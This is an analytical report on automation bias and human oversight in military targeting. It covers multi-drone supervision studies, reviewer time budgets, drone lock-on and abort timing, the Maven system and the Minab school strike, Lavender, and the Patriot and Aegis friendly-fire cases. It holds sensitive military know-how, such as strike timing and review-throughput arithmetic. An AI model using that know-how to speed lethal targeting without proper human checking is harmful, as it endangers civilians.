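| **Enemy tanks correctly identified** | 92% | 92% |
| **Warning-light tasks completed correctly** | 91% | 71% |
| **Average time to accept or reject a new route** | 6.1 seconds | 7.7 seconds |
| **Average time to respond to an unknown aircraft** | 8.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| **Cadets' rating of their workload** | 4.2 | 7.0 |

The cadets identified as many tanks with five drones as with three, although almost everything else got worse. This suggests that adding drones does not always make target judgement less accurate. The researchers had ranked the tanks above the warning light, where performance fell most sharply, so the cadets may have kept up with the tanks by neglecting the light.

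The tanks were in still images, however, so they could not drive away while a cadet was busy with something else. The paper also doesn't give a separate figure for how often cadets marked friendly tanks as enemy, the mistake that matters most in a strike. Cadets had to reject any new route that crossed a threat area or another drone's path, which could have tested for automation bias, but the paper gives only their response times. The researchers suspected that an emergency such as a fire on board would make two or three drones the sensible limit.

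In other experiments, operators have controlled many more drones. *Automation and Multiple UA Control*, by van Dijk and de Reus, cites one by Cummings and Guerlain in which operators could control up to twelve highly autonomous aircraft. Such figures depend on what the researchers counted as control, because twelve drones that need an occasional change of route are less work than three whose video someone has to interpret.

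### Whether one faulty drone spoils trust in the rest

Jackson found that distrust of an unreliable drone can spread to a reliable collision-avoidance aid. If distrust also spreads from one drone to others in the group, the operator may waste time rechecking reliable drones or reject their correct identifications.

In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, Shaw (2022) had 161 students supervise four simulated drones while software labelled target vehicles as friendly or enemy. For some students, all four drones always gave correct labels, while for the others, one drone was right only 70 per cent of the time. Before answering, students could look at a photograph of the vehicle for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. Some knew each drone's accuracy in advance and learned after each answer whether they had been right.

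Students who had a faulty drone but no information about accuracy trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often, so they trusted the three good drones too little and the faulty one too much. Students who had the information trusted the faulty drone less than the others, but this improved their identifications only slightly. Telling operators which drone is unreliable may therefore change their opinion of it more than their decisions.

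The four drones' labels were right 92.5 per cent of the time overall, so a student who knew that some labels were wrong, but not which drone they came from, had good reason to treat them all as equally reliable. The students could have found the faulty drone by checking photographs and keeping a tally for each drone, but that is a lot to do while supervising the other three.

Experienced pilots responded differently in a study led by Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports that 13 current and retired fighter pilots each flew six missions in a cockpit simulator with four accompanying drones. In four of the missions, one drone was faulty. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose a drone to strike a ground target. The faulty drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the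 others, but it increased their mental workload. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no significant difference.

Lyons noted that the sample was small and that other researchers need to repeat the study. With 13 pilots, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate spread of distrust. The fault was also easy to attribute to one drone. Mator and Piper explain in slides on the design, *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, that the faulty drone lagged behind its formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report the fault within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. The pilots were therefore more like Shaw's informed students than the uninformed ones, and the difference between the two studies may be due as much to information as to experience.

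How much one drone's error should lower an operator's trust in the others also depends on the kind of fault. If a drone lags in formation, the problem may be its own, and there is little reason to doubt the other three. If it labels a bus as a military truck and all the drones use the same recognition software, the others would probably make the same mistake, so the operator should trust them less too. Lyons's pilots did not face this situation, and in Shaw's experiment the other three drones were always right.

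### The case for handing over the flying

One pilot with five self-flying bombers might judge targets better than five pilots who each fly one by hand. A pilot who has just steered through 25 minutes of darkness and jamming arrives tired and still has to control the aircraft while studying the picture. If software does the flying, the pilot can give the target full attention. In the laboratory studies of complacency, people caught the software's failures very efficiently when watching for them was their only task. Cummings and Mitchell's results also offer some support, since participants dealt with problems faster with the two more automated versions.

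But operators do not necessarily give their freed attention to the target. One of those two versions pointed out busy periods in the schedule and recommended changes. Its users, who had four drones to supervise, became fixated on improving the schedule and gave less attention to the drones, some of which waited longer as a result. Following a recommendation solved one conflict but sometimes created another, which then needed more attention.

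A pilot who connects only at the end also misses the approach. Had they followed the road for ten minutes, they might know that the covered truck below had stopped at a market. Cummings and Mitchell discuss the time operators need to rebuild their understanding when they switch to another drone, but could not measure it separately from the time operators spent on the problem itself. If rebuilding takes one minute of a five-minute connection, the pilot has four minutes left to judge the target.

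Commanders also decide how to use the time that automation saves. On the assumed figures, a pilot overseeing five bombers is free for 30 minutes of each 55-minute cycle. A commander could use that time to double the length of every check, with five minutes to spare, or to add six more bombers. Only the longer checks would improve judgement, but a force that adopted the system because it lacked pilots will be tempted to add bombers.

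### A fair test

A fair test would separate the benefit of automated flight from the harm to judgement of adding drones. Working drone crews would judge the same targets under three conditions: flying one drone by hand, supervising one that flies itself, and supervising five that fly themselves. If the opposing argument is right, judgement should improve between the first condition and the second, and most of the improvement should remain in the third. If the test compared only the first and third conditions, the benefit of not having to fly could mask the harm of handling five drones.

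The software would label the targets in every condition, with a few planted errors. The researchers would record how often crews accepted wrong labels, rejected right ones and overlooked people or vehicles that the software had not marked. They would also need to know whether crews looked at the video before accepting a label. *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009) is a partial model for this, since its experiments varied both the number of drone videos and whether automation helped people find the target.

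The drones should arrive one at a time in some trials and together in others, and researchers should report errors both per target and per mission. A pilot with five bombers judges five times as many targets as a pilot with one, so the same error rate would mean five times as many mistakes per pilot.

Such a test would have to be much larger than the experiments with 12 or 13 people. Researchers would need about 200 wrong labels in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent in the share that crews accept, or more if some crews are consistently more careful than others. Forty crews would be enough if each saw five wrong labels. Researchers could instead show many more errors to fewer crews, but those crews would soon learn to distrust the software and would check it more closely than they would on a real mission.

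## How time pressure and volume change an approval

An operator controlling five drones divides attention between their video feeds. Reviewers in a targeting cell, a team that prepares and checks targets for a commander, divide their attention between target files, and software can add files faster than people can read them. More files leave less attention for each one, so approvals can get worse even if the software and the reviewers are as good as before.

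### The steps and the time they take

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, describe targeting as a cycle in which people designate, identify, analyse, track, vet and approve targets, and can use software at every step. For example, a covered truck might appear in a reviewer's queue as a candidate target. The reviewer opens the evidence, checks what the truck is and who or what is near it, and records a decision. Someone may still be able to stop the strike until the weapon arrives.

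Twenty reviewers on eight-hour shifts have 9,600 minutes between them. If 1,000 candidates arrive during the shift, each gets 9.6 minutes. Breaks and second checks reduce this, and so does fixed work such as loading the file and recording the decision. With *R* reviewers who each work *M* minutes, *N* candidates, *k* looks at each candidate and *f* minutes of fixed work per look, the time left for checking is

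*RM* / (*Nk*) − *f*

The table assumes two minutes of fixed work per look.

| 20 reviewers on eight-hour shifts | Time per look | Time left for checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 candidates, no breaks, one look each | 9.6 minutes | 7.6 minutes |
| The same, with an hour of breaks per reviewer | 8.4 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| The same, with a second reviewer for every candidate | 4.2 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
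| The same, with 2,000 candidates | 2.1 minutes | 6 seconds |

When the number of candidates doubles in the last row, the time per look halves and the time for checking almost disappears. Reviewers cannot skip the record, because a strike cannot go ahead without it, so all the lost time comes out of the checks in the middle. Reviewers probably drop the check on the surroundings first, because the software labels the truck but may not flag the family in the next yard. This is an inference from the experiments on omission errors, none of which timed the steps of a real approval.

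Software can also give reviewers more time to judge each candidate. If it assembles the file and cuts the fixed work per candidate from two minutes to 12 seconds, reviewers with 2,000 candidates regain nearly two minutes for each one. They keep that time only if nobody sends them more candidates as a result.

Candidates also arrive in bunches, which an average arrival rate doesn't show. If each review takes 9.6 minutes, 20 reviewers clear 125 candidates an hour. If 500 arrive in one hour, 375 are still waiting when it ends, and clearing them takes three more hours even if no others arrive. To review all 500 within the hour, the reviewers could spend only 2.4 minutes on each.

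Some of this pressure comes from the target. A truck that stops for ten minutes has to be checked within that time, and an approval given three hours ago is based on a scene that has since changed. Against a moving target, a quick approval may be safer than a slow one. This reason to hurry usually doesn't apply to buildings.

Shereshevsky, whose experiment with Israeli personnel found no automation bias, is more worried about volume. In his hypothetical example, a human-led process might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. A single reviewer working an eight-hour shift would then have 9.6 minutes for each target.

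Shereshevsky's objection would stand even if every identification were correct. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and armed forces have often left such targets alone, sometimes because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. A commander who receives 100 candidate targets a year can ask whether each strike is worth making, but one who receives 50 a day may have no time to ask. Shereshevsky acknowledges that his argument is theoretical and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

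### What the operator decides at lock-on

With terminal guidance, the operator has to finish most of the checking before lock-on. An operator who marks a truck on the screen, for example, is deciding that it is military and that the strike need not be called off because of people nearby. The operator also has to check that the software has selected the truck and not the wall behind it. The drone then stores an image of the target and follows it, even if it moves. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), drones of this kind could not distinguish targets by themselves and relied on a person to choose.

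If the operator locks on to a truck from 500 metres away and the drone flies at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour), it hits 20 seconds later. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 30 metres in that time, so someone who was well clear of the truck at lock-on can be beside it at impact. The truck may pull in behind a bus, or the software may lose track of it. Footage published in January 2024 showed a Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, lock onto an armoured vehicle and then swerve into a pile of debris at the last moment.

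While the link holds, the operator may still be able to break off the attack, though not for the full 20 seconds. If the operator takes three seconds to notice a change and react, and the drone takes two to turn away, the last change the operator can act on comes five seconds before impact, when the drone is 125 metres from the target.

The picture may still be poor at that distance. If a camera has a 90-degree field of view and a picture 640 pixels wide, a seven-metre truck appears less than five pixels long at 500 metres and 18 pixels long at 125 metres. The operator gets a good view only when it is too late to use it, unless a second drone is filming from closer. The camera figures are assumed, but the result fits a Ukrainian drone manufacturer's complaint, cited by the Institute for the Study of War, that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

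If jamming cuts the link after lock-on, the operator can no longer abort. A hand-flown drone that loses its link will probably miss, so jamming used to stop some bad strikes as well as good ones. Terminal guidance lets both continue. A designer could make the drone turn away when the link fails, but that would defeat the guidance's main purpose, which is to get through jamming. An operator who expects jamming should therefore treat lock-on as final and not lock on to any target that needs a second look.

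### What these drones could do by late 2026

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI-equipped drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said that terminal guidance usually worked on fixed-wing drones, but that small quadcopters were hard to bring within range and had trouble following moving targets. Both armies were putting more effort into fibre-optic drones.

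Reports from 2026 describe wider use of lock-on. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026), citing Forces News, reported that Ukrainian drones could lock onto vehicles or people, track them over the last several hundred metres and continue under heavy jamming. Mukhina prices a night-flying FPV drone with "auto-capture", another name for lock-on, at about $700. A drone that finds and destroys targets as part of a swarm would cost an estimated $2,000 to $3,000.

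Drones that choose their own targets, such as Ukraine's carrier-launched models, had reached the front in small numbers, but it was unclear how well they worked. In May 2025, Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones a day that selected targets and could strike without an operator's authorisation. They flew in test groups of two to six.

Most claims of success come from people with a commercial interest. Maksym Savanevskyi, whose company makes auto-capture modules, told a Ukrainian defence outlet that the modules make a radio-controlled drone two to four times more effective. Litnarovych cites a figure of up to four times for inexperienced operators. Neither claim includes a count of hits and misses or any figure for wrong targets.

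If the claims are true, the drones are "effective" in the sense that they hit what the operator selected. Suppose operators select 100 targets, five of them wrongly, and hand-flown drones hit 20. On average, they hit one wrong target. If guidance triples the number of hits, that rises to three. Operators make the same share of mistakes, but each mistaken selection is three times as likely to kill someone.

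### The Maven Smart System

Maven works on a far larger scale than an FPV team. At a conference held by Palantir, which makes Maven, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described its use in the war against Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposed the direction of attack and the munitions. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes personnel planning strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program.

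The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency predates that war. Kahn and colleagues, citing earlier research by Probasco, write that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. They also write that Maven cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. Because 2,000 to 20 is the same ratio, this may be the staffing comparison restated.

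If the two cells handled the same number of targets, each person in the 20-person cell was responsible for 100 times as many as each person in the 2,000-person cell. The human judgement given to each target did not necessarily fall by the same factor, because many of the 2,000 may have spent their days moving information between systems, which software can do with little loss. The comparison would be more informative about approvals if it included how long someone in each cell spent checking a target's identity and surroundings, and how many wrong targets each cell approved.

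The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process vast quantities of information while people made the final decision on what to attack and when. Both accounts could be accurate, because a person can make the final decision about a target that software put at the top of the list.

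### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. No drone crew fired the missiles, but the strike is relevant because Pentagon investigators examined how much people had relied on a targeting aid.

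What is known about the role of AI in the strike comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists. In May, Cooper said that preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with US forces. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in one other strike. That legal finding does not settle how much software contributed. In mid-October, the Pentagon still had not released its own report and described the inquiry as ongoing, though officials said it had been nearly complete for months.

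The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Satellite images showed changes going back nearly a decade, including walls, separate entrances and a playground. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* relays a Bloomberg report that an analyst had noticed some of these changes by 2019. The analyst's note went into a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to The New York Times (2026), officers at Central Command created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

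The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Before the attack, staff used it to do in minutes much of the target-list work that had taken hours in earlier wars. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which summarises the report, adds that no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut those teams. Palantir replied that others were responsible for the data in the system and for detecting faulty intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed.

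If the officials are right, this was an omission error in which staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Palantir says finding bad records was not its responsibility. It has since added functions that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. These should catch some errors, and a person familiar with the matter said they had already identified anomalies. But they also give staff more reason to trust an unflagged file, so a stale record that the functions miss may get even less human attention.

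Semafor's sources blamed people and not AI, and the outdated database would have misled planners even if they had not used AI. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless someone compared old satellite images with new ones, and it was unclear whether anyone had requested that comparison. More time with the same file would not have revealed a school, so a legal minimum review time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to check information outside the file.

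Time pressure still mattered, because it discouraged people from looking further. According to the officials, the order for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for finalising targets, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This averages one every 86 seconds, but staff could spend longer on each approval because they could prepare files in advance and work on many at once. CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026), alleged that senior officers ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The deadline came from the plan of attack, since the building had been there for years and could not move.

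### Lavender and the 20-second approvals

Israeli forces used the Lavender system in Gaza to search large databases of suspected combatants and recommend people as targets. Its recommendations are harder to check than a box that software draws around a truck on video. Nadibaidze and colleagues explain that a machine-learning system can infer a person's link to an armed group from their contacts. An officer cannot confirm such a link by looking at video.

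Early press reports said officers spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's recommendations. At that speed, the 20 reviewers in the earlier example could review 28,800 candidates in a shift. Twenty seconds is enough to read a name and a score, but not to investigate a person's contacts.

Kahn and colleagues dispute this account in a footnote. They say that reports of operators having only seconds to decide are "likely incorrect" and, citing a 2024 article by Dwoskin, that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They give no alternative figure for review time. Their explanation places responsibility on the commander who decided what level of confidence was enough, rather than on a hurried officer. Both explanations could be true, because once a commander accepts the system's score as sufficient, officers lose the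 main reason to spend longer than 20 seconds on a review.

Neither version demonstrates automation bias. That would require evidence that officers had the time and permission to check a recommendation but accepted it without checking.

### Points for confirmed strikes

Ukraine gives its drone units points for confirmed strikes, which they can exchange for equipment. The scheme directs drones to the units that use them most successfully, which is sensible for an army short of both drones and people. The scheme could also make crews more willing to accept a doubtful target identification.

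Suppose a crew thinks a truck is military with probability *p*. A confirmed strike on a military target earns *P* points, and a strike on a civilian one costs *C* points. On points alone, the strike is worth making if

*p* > *C* / (*P* + *C*)

If a wrong strike did no harm, any chance above zero that the target is correct would be enough to approve it. If a wrong strike does as much harm as a right one does good, the crew should be more than 50 per cent sure before approving, and if it does nine times as much harm, more than 90 per cent sure.

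Real crews have other reasons to be careful. A drone used on a bread van can't be used on a gun, and most soldiers do not want to kill civilians. Video confirmation could also help if the people who award the points refuse them for doubtful targets. But they would see much the same picture as the crew, so if the crew misidentified a truck, they may too.

Nobody appears to have published evidence that links the points to misidentified targets. A useful study would sample strikes from before and after a change in the points for one type of target, and have analysts who did not know the dates judge whether each identification was justified. If raising the points led to more strikes on that type of target but no more unjustified identifications, the scheme would be working as intended.

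### Whether the operator or the commander chose the risk

Two reviewers may approve the same wrong label for different reasons. One has 30 seconds and uses them all to watch the video, leaving no time to look at the yard next door. This mistake comes mainly from the time limit, which the person who set it can change. The other reviewer has ten minutes but shows automation bias by approving after 15 seconds without opening the video.

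A commander can also choose an error rate by choosing the software's confidence setting. Suppose the software proposes 400 targets at a strict setting, 20 of them wrong, and 1,000 at a looser setting, 100 of them wrong. The error rate rises from 5 to 10 per cent, but 80 of the 600 extra targets are wrong, which is more than one in eight. If the commander orders reviewers to accept every target that meets the looser setting, those 80 errors are the expected result of the order.

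In the officials' account of Minab, the order for a massive opening assault shortened the time available, and some staff expected Maven to find errors that they could have checked for themselves. Without the full report, nobody outside the inquiry can say how much each factor contributed.

A unit could test whether its reviewers approve wrong labels because of time pressure or automation bias. It would log how long reviewers had, how long they used and what evidence they opened, then plant some wrong labels and allow extra time on a random half of them. If reviewers caught more errors with the extra time, the limit had been too short. If they left the extra time unused and approved just as many wrong labels, the problem would be bias. The trial would have to run for a while, because people who have worked for months under a 30-second limit may keep to 30 seconds after the commander lifts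 it.

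## How training and doctrine change reliance on automation

A reviewer who approves a target after 15 seconds may be doing what the unit taught. The best-documented evidence that organisations can teach people to trust software comes from air defence, where crews have worked since the 1980s with systems that can identify a target and fire at it. A 2024 study by Kahn and colleagues compared two of these systems, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors to them, but the Army and Navy prepared their crews to treat the software differently.

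### How the Army came to trust Patriot

On either system, the crew can identify each radar track by hand, from its speed, position and signals, or let the software do it. The software can also rank the threats and leave the firing to a person. In the most automatic mode, it fires unless someone stops it. In every mode, one clue to a track's identity is IFF (identification friend or foe), equipment that lets a friendly aircraft answer a coded radio query.

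When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised against using its automatic mode, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, explains that engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, which was meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many friendly aircraft fly.

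In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used the system's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army became confident in it. The Army then reduced crews' training and assigned less experienced people to them. By 2002, its guidance made automatic engagement the default, partly because crews have very little time to decide how to respond to a ballistic missile.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

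On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed, that Patriot's criteria for identifying such missiles were broad, and that the rules of engagement did too little to protect friendly aircraft. The UK Ministry of Defence also listed firing doctrine and crew training among the contributing factors.

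The US investigation found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If so, the crew's trust in the software was at least partly the Army's decision, and automation bias is hard to separate from obedience.

The battery was also operating "autonomously", which seems to mean that it was working without its headquarters, not that the software was firing by itself, since FlightGlobal (2004) attributes this to the battery's communications equipment. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that recommended both operating Patriot manually and avoiding "autonomous fire units". Manual operation gives the crew more control over the software, and avoiding autonomous units means the crew has someone else to ask.

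After the Tornado's loss, the batteries stayed in automatic mode, but commanders kept launchers on standby so they could take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer wanted only to prepare, but the first launcher to become ready fired automatically. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

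In a third incident, a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16. The F-16's pilot fired first and disabled the battery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives the friendly-fire rate as 18 per cent. The rate is that high partly because there were few enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights. If each flight was one chance to make a mistake, Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft about once in every 20,500 flights. If Patriot had engaged 90 enemy missiles and made the same two mistakes over the same number of flights, the friendly-fire rate would have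 been about 2 per cent.

The Board concluded that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. In effect, the Army had kept trusting the automation as much as it would have under heavy attack.

### The *Vincennes* and the Navy's approach

The Navy leaned towards human judgement. Kahn and colleagues write that several qualified sailors help to identify each track in an Aegis engagement, and can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned crews that IFF equipment might be faulty. But it also told them they must assume a contact was an enemy if it gave no correct reply and time was short, so doubting the equipment could make a crew more likely to fire.

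This approach did not prevent the USS *Vincennes* from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards the ship. The crew was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had suggested an attack was likely that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*.

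The crew acted against the system's correct output, but this does not prove algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew did not seem to recognise what the system was showing, and they cite later Navy research that pointed to the display's design and to confirmation bias. A sailor who reads correctly that an aircraft is climbing but rejects the information needs different training from one who expects an attack and misreads the aircraft as descending.

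| | Patriot before the 2003 shootings | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| **Default** | Automatic engagement | A preference for decisions by people |
| **People who identify tracks** | Two in the battery's control van, with a battalion post above them | Several qualified officers and sailors |
| **Experience** | Often inexperienced people in key posts | Qualified crew, but Kahn and colleagues give no figures |
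| **Training** | Mostly routine drills | Continual training, with warnings about faulty equipment |
| **Culture** | React quickly and trust the system | Responsibility rests with the crew |
| **Best-known error** | Crew fired on a friendly aircraft that the software had misidentified | Crew fired on an airliner that the software had identified correctly |

### How much the comparison can prove

The errors fit each service's approach, but comparing two services cannot establish that doctrine caused them. The Army often faced ballistic missiles that left seconds to decide, while the *Vincennes* faced an airliner in the middle of a sea battle. Kahn and colleagues chose cases in which something had gone badly wrong, and they have no count of how often Navy crews correctly overruled Aegis or Army crews stopped Patriot from making a mistake. The Navy manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes*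 shooting, so its warnings may have been written in response to the disaster and may not reflect how that crew had trained.

Patriot's own history is better evidence, because the service and much of the equipment stayed the same while the Army's guidance changed. Operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but Hawley found that this did not reach crew training. He had warned about the automatic mode in 1992, so he was partly judging his own prediction. However, the Defense Science Board independently concluded that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also blamed poor IFF and weak communications, and cautioned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes. Training probably contributed to the shootings, but nobody can say whether better-trained crews would have prevented them.

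The Army later tried something close to the Navy's arrangement. For a test in 2006, it added a coordination centre to the Patriot battalion, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis ship. The test could have shown whether more people with a wider view made better decisions, but the soldiers had not reached the required standard on the new software, and errors like those of 2003 recurred. It was therefore unclear whether the centre was a bad idea or the crews were unprepared to use it.

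### Three levels of cause

Kahn and colleagues divide the causes of automation bias into three levels. The user level covers a person's knowledge, experience and confidence. Their example is a Tesla driver who died in 2016 while watching a film, after ignoring repeated alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The technical level covers how a system behaves and presents information. Airbus, for instance, builds aircraft that stop pilots from exceeding certain limits, while Boeing lets pilots override them. Both have good safety records, although accidents have followed when pilots misunderstood what the automation was doing. The organisational level covers training, procedures and official priorities, and the examples are the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems.

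All three causes contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The design allowed a "ready" order to launch a missile. The Army had put crews trained largely in routine drills in charge of an improvised procedure during a war. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, for failing to stop the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair. A reprimand would also have left the other two causes in place, so the next officer could have given the same order.

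### How Ukraine trains drone operators

The Army's faith in routine drills is a warning for drone forces, which have to train many people quickly. *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026) describes the usual Ukrainian route. A recruit completes 51 days of basic training, which includes an introduction to drones, and then spends about five weeks at a drone centre. Unit courses follow, lasting three to four weeks at the 1st Azov Corps. Finally, new operators shadow a front-line team, which the person in charge of that stage considers the most important part. An Azov recruit therefore trains for 15 or 16 weeks before the shadowing starts.

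Many people in Ukraine take civilian drone courses before army training. Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* reports that students at one army training centre need 39 days for a small Mavic quadcopter and nearly two months for an FPV drone. Few fail, but the centre sends some to their units with a warning that they need more practice. In the 4th Heavy Brigade, an average pilot then flies for about three months under supervision before handling most missions alone.

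In two interviews in the third quarter of 2025, one interviewee estimated that the General Staff sets about 70 per cent of the drone-centre curriculum and the other said 80 per cent, so the figures are rough. Instructors choose the rest. This division is sensible because a central curriculum can give everyone the same minimum training while instructors add recent experience. Instructors at one centre must also practise with experienced operators for two or three days a month, and they could use this time to collect examples of software errors.

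Ukrainian drone schools prepare students for things to go wrong. Kyiv Post describes a simulator called FPV Battleground, which reproduces wind, jamming and the loss of the radio link in the final approach. In *Interview with founders of Ukrainian Global Drone Academy* (Svitlyk, 2026), the founders of a private school say their six-day basic course includes scenarios in which students must correct mistakes. They say they also try to break the habit of staring at the screen and losing track of everything else. The school has a commercial interest in these claims, and the interview gives no measurements of how well the training works.

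Most of these exercises concern failures that are hard to miss. When a jammer cuts the link, the picture breaks up and the drone stops responding. But if software labels a bread van as a military truck, the picture stays clear and the van gets the same box as a real target. A pilot may therefore be excellent at flying through interference but have had no practice at doubting a label. None of the accounts from Matlack and Gill, Kyiv Post or the academy describes an exercise in which recognition software gives a wrong label without indicating any uncertainty.

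### Training over a battlefield

In 2019, American Reaper crews went almost directly into combat after about a month of fundamentals and two and a half months of qualification training. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that one 23-year-old pilot received a strike request as soon as he sat down, and fired his first shot less than ten minutes later. Demand for missions was so high that crews did the "vast majority" of their training for higher qualifications while flying over combat zones. If a crew was not qualified to strike, a qualified pilot took over before anyone fired.

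Students who train on real missions can hand the controls to a qualified pilot before a weapon is released, but that pilot may still act on a wrong identification made before the handover. Real missions expose students to poor images and ambiguous behaviour that a simulator might leave out. However, an instructor cannot safely test students by adding a false label to video that soldiers on the ground are relying on. Students may also get no feedback on their judgements, because if a truck drives out of view, nobody may ever find out what it was carrying.

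Colonel Cheater, the wing commander who wanted crews to specialise, hoped that by the end of 2019 the Air Force could take one squadron at a time out of combat to train. The magazine's account describes a shortage that the Air Force was trying to end, and crews may train differently now. Time away from combat would help with automation bias only if crews spent part of it on exercises with known answers.

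### Knowledge, skill and experience of errors

Three things could better prepare an operator for software that mislabels a truck: knowing that recognition software often fails on scenes unlike those its developers used, being good at recognising trucks without help, and having seen this particular software mistake snow-covered vans for military vehicles. The evidence for each is different.

Evidence that general knowledge about automation reduces bias is mixed. The nine-country aircraft survey found a link between AI background and changed answers, but it did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so the link is weak evidence that such learning changes judgement. Skitka's experiment is stronger evidence because she gave students different instructions, but teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced only commission errors. An operator who knows that software can be wrong still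 does not know which unmarked part of the picture to search.

Skill at the task should help, and in the aircraft survey, people who did well in practice changed their answers less often. But this too is only an association, and operators can't use their skill if they have no time to look at the picture.

In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), exposing people to rare failures of an automated aid during training made them check its later diagnoses more thoroughly. The 24 participants, who were not drone crew members, managed a simulated industrial process with the aid, which diagnosed faults. Those who checked least were also more likely to follow wrong advice, which is called a commission error. This suggests that the training could prevent such errors, but the experiment was too small to reliably estimate how many.

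Instructors would have to plant errors in training exercises, because good software makes too few for trainees to practise catching. If a recognition aid is right 95 per cent of the time, a trainee who sees 20 of its labels has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no errors. But a trainee who sees ten wrong labels in 20 may learn to reject good advice, so instructors should tell trainees how often the software fails in real use, and score them on the correct labels they reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

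After 2003, the Army added incidents like the two shootings to its Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley writes that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when crews faced unscripted situations they had not trained for. Crews may learn to recognise the failures that instructors show them without getting better at noticing new ones. They also had little chance to build wider expertise, because training had not become much longer and soldiers still moved on before they were fully proficient.

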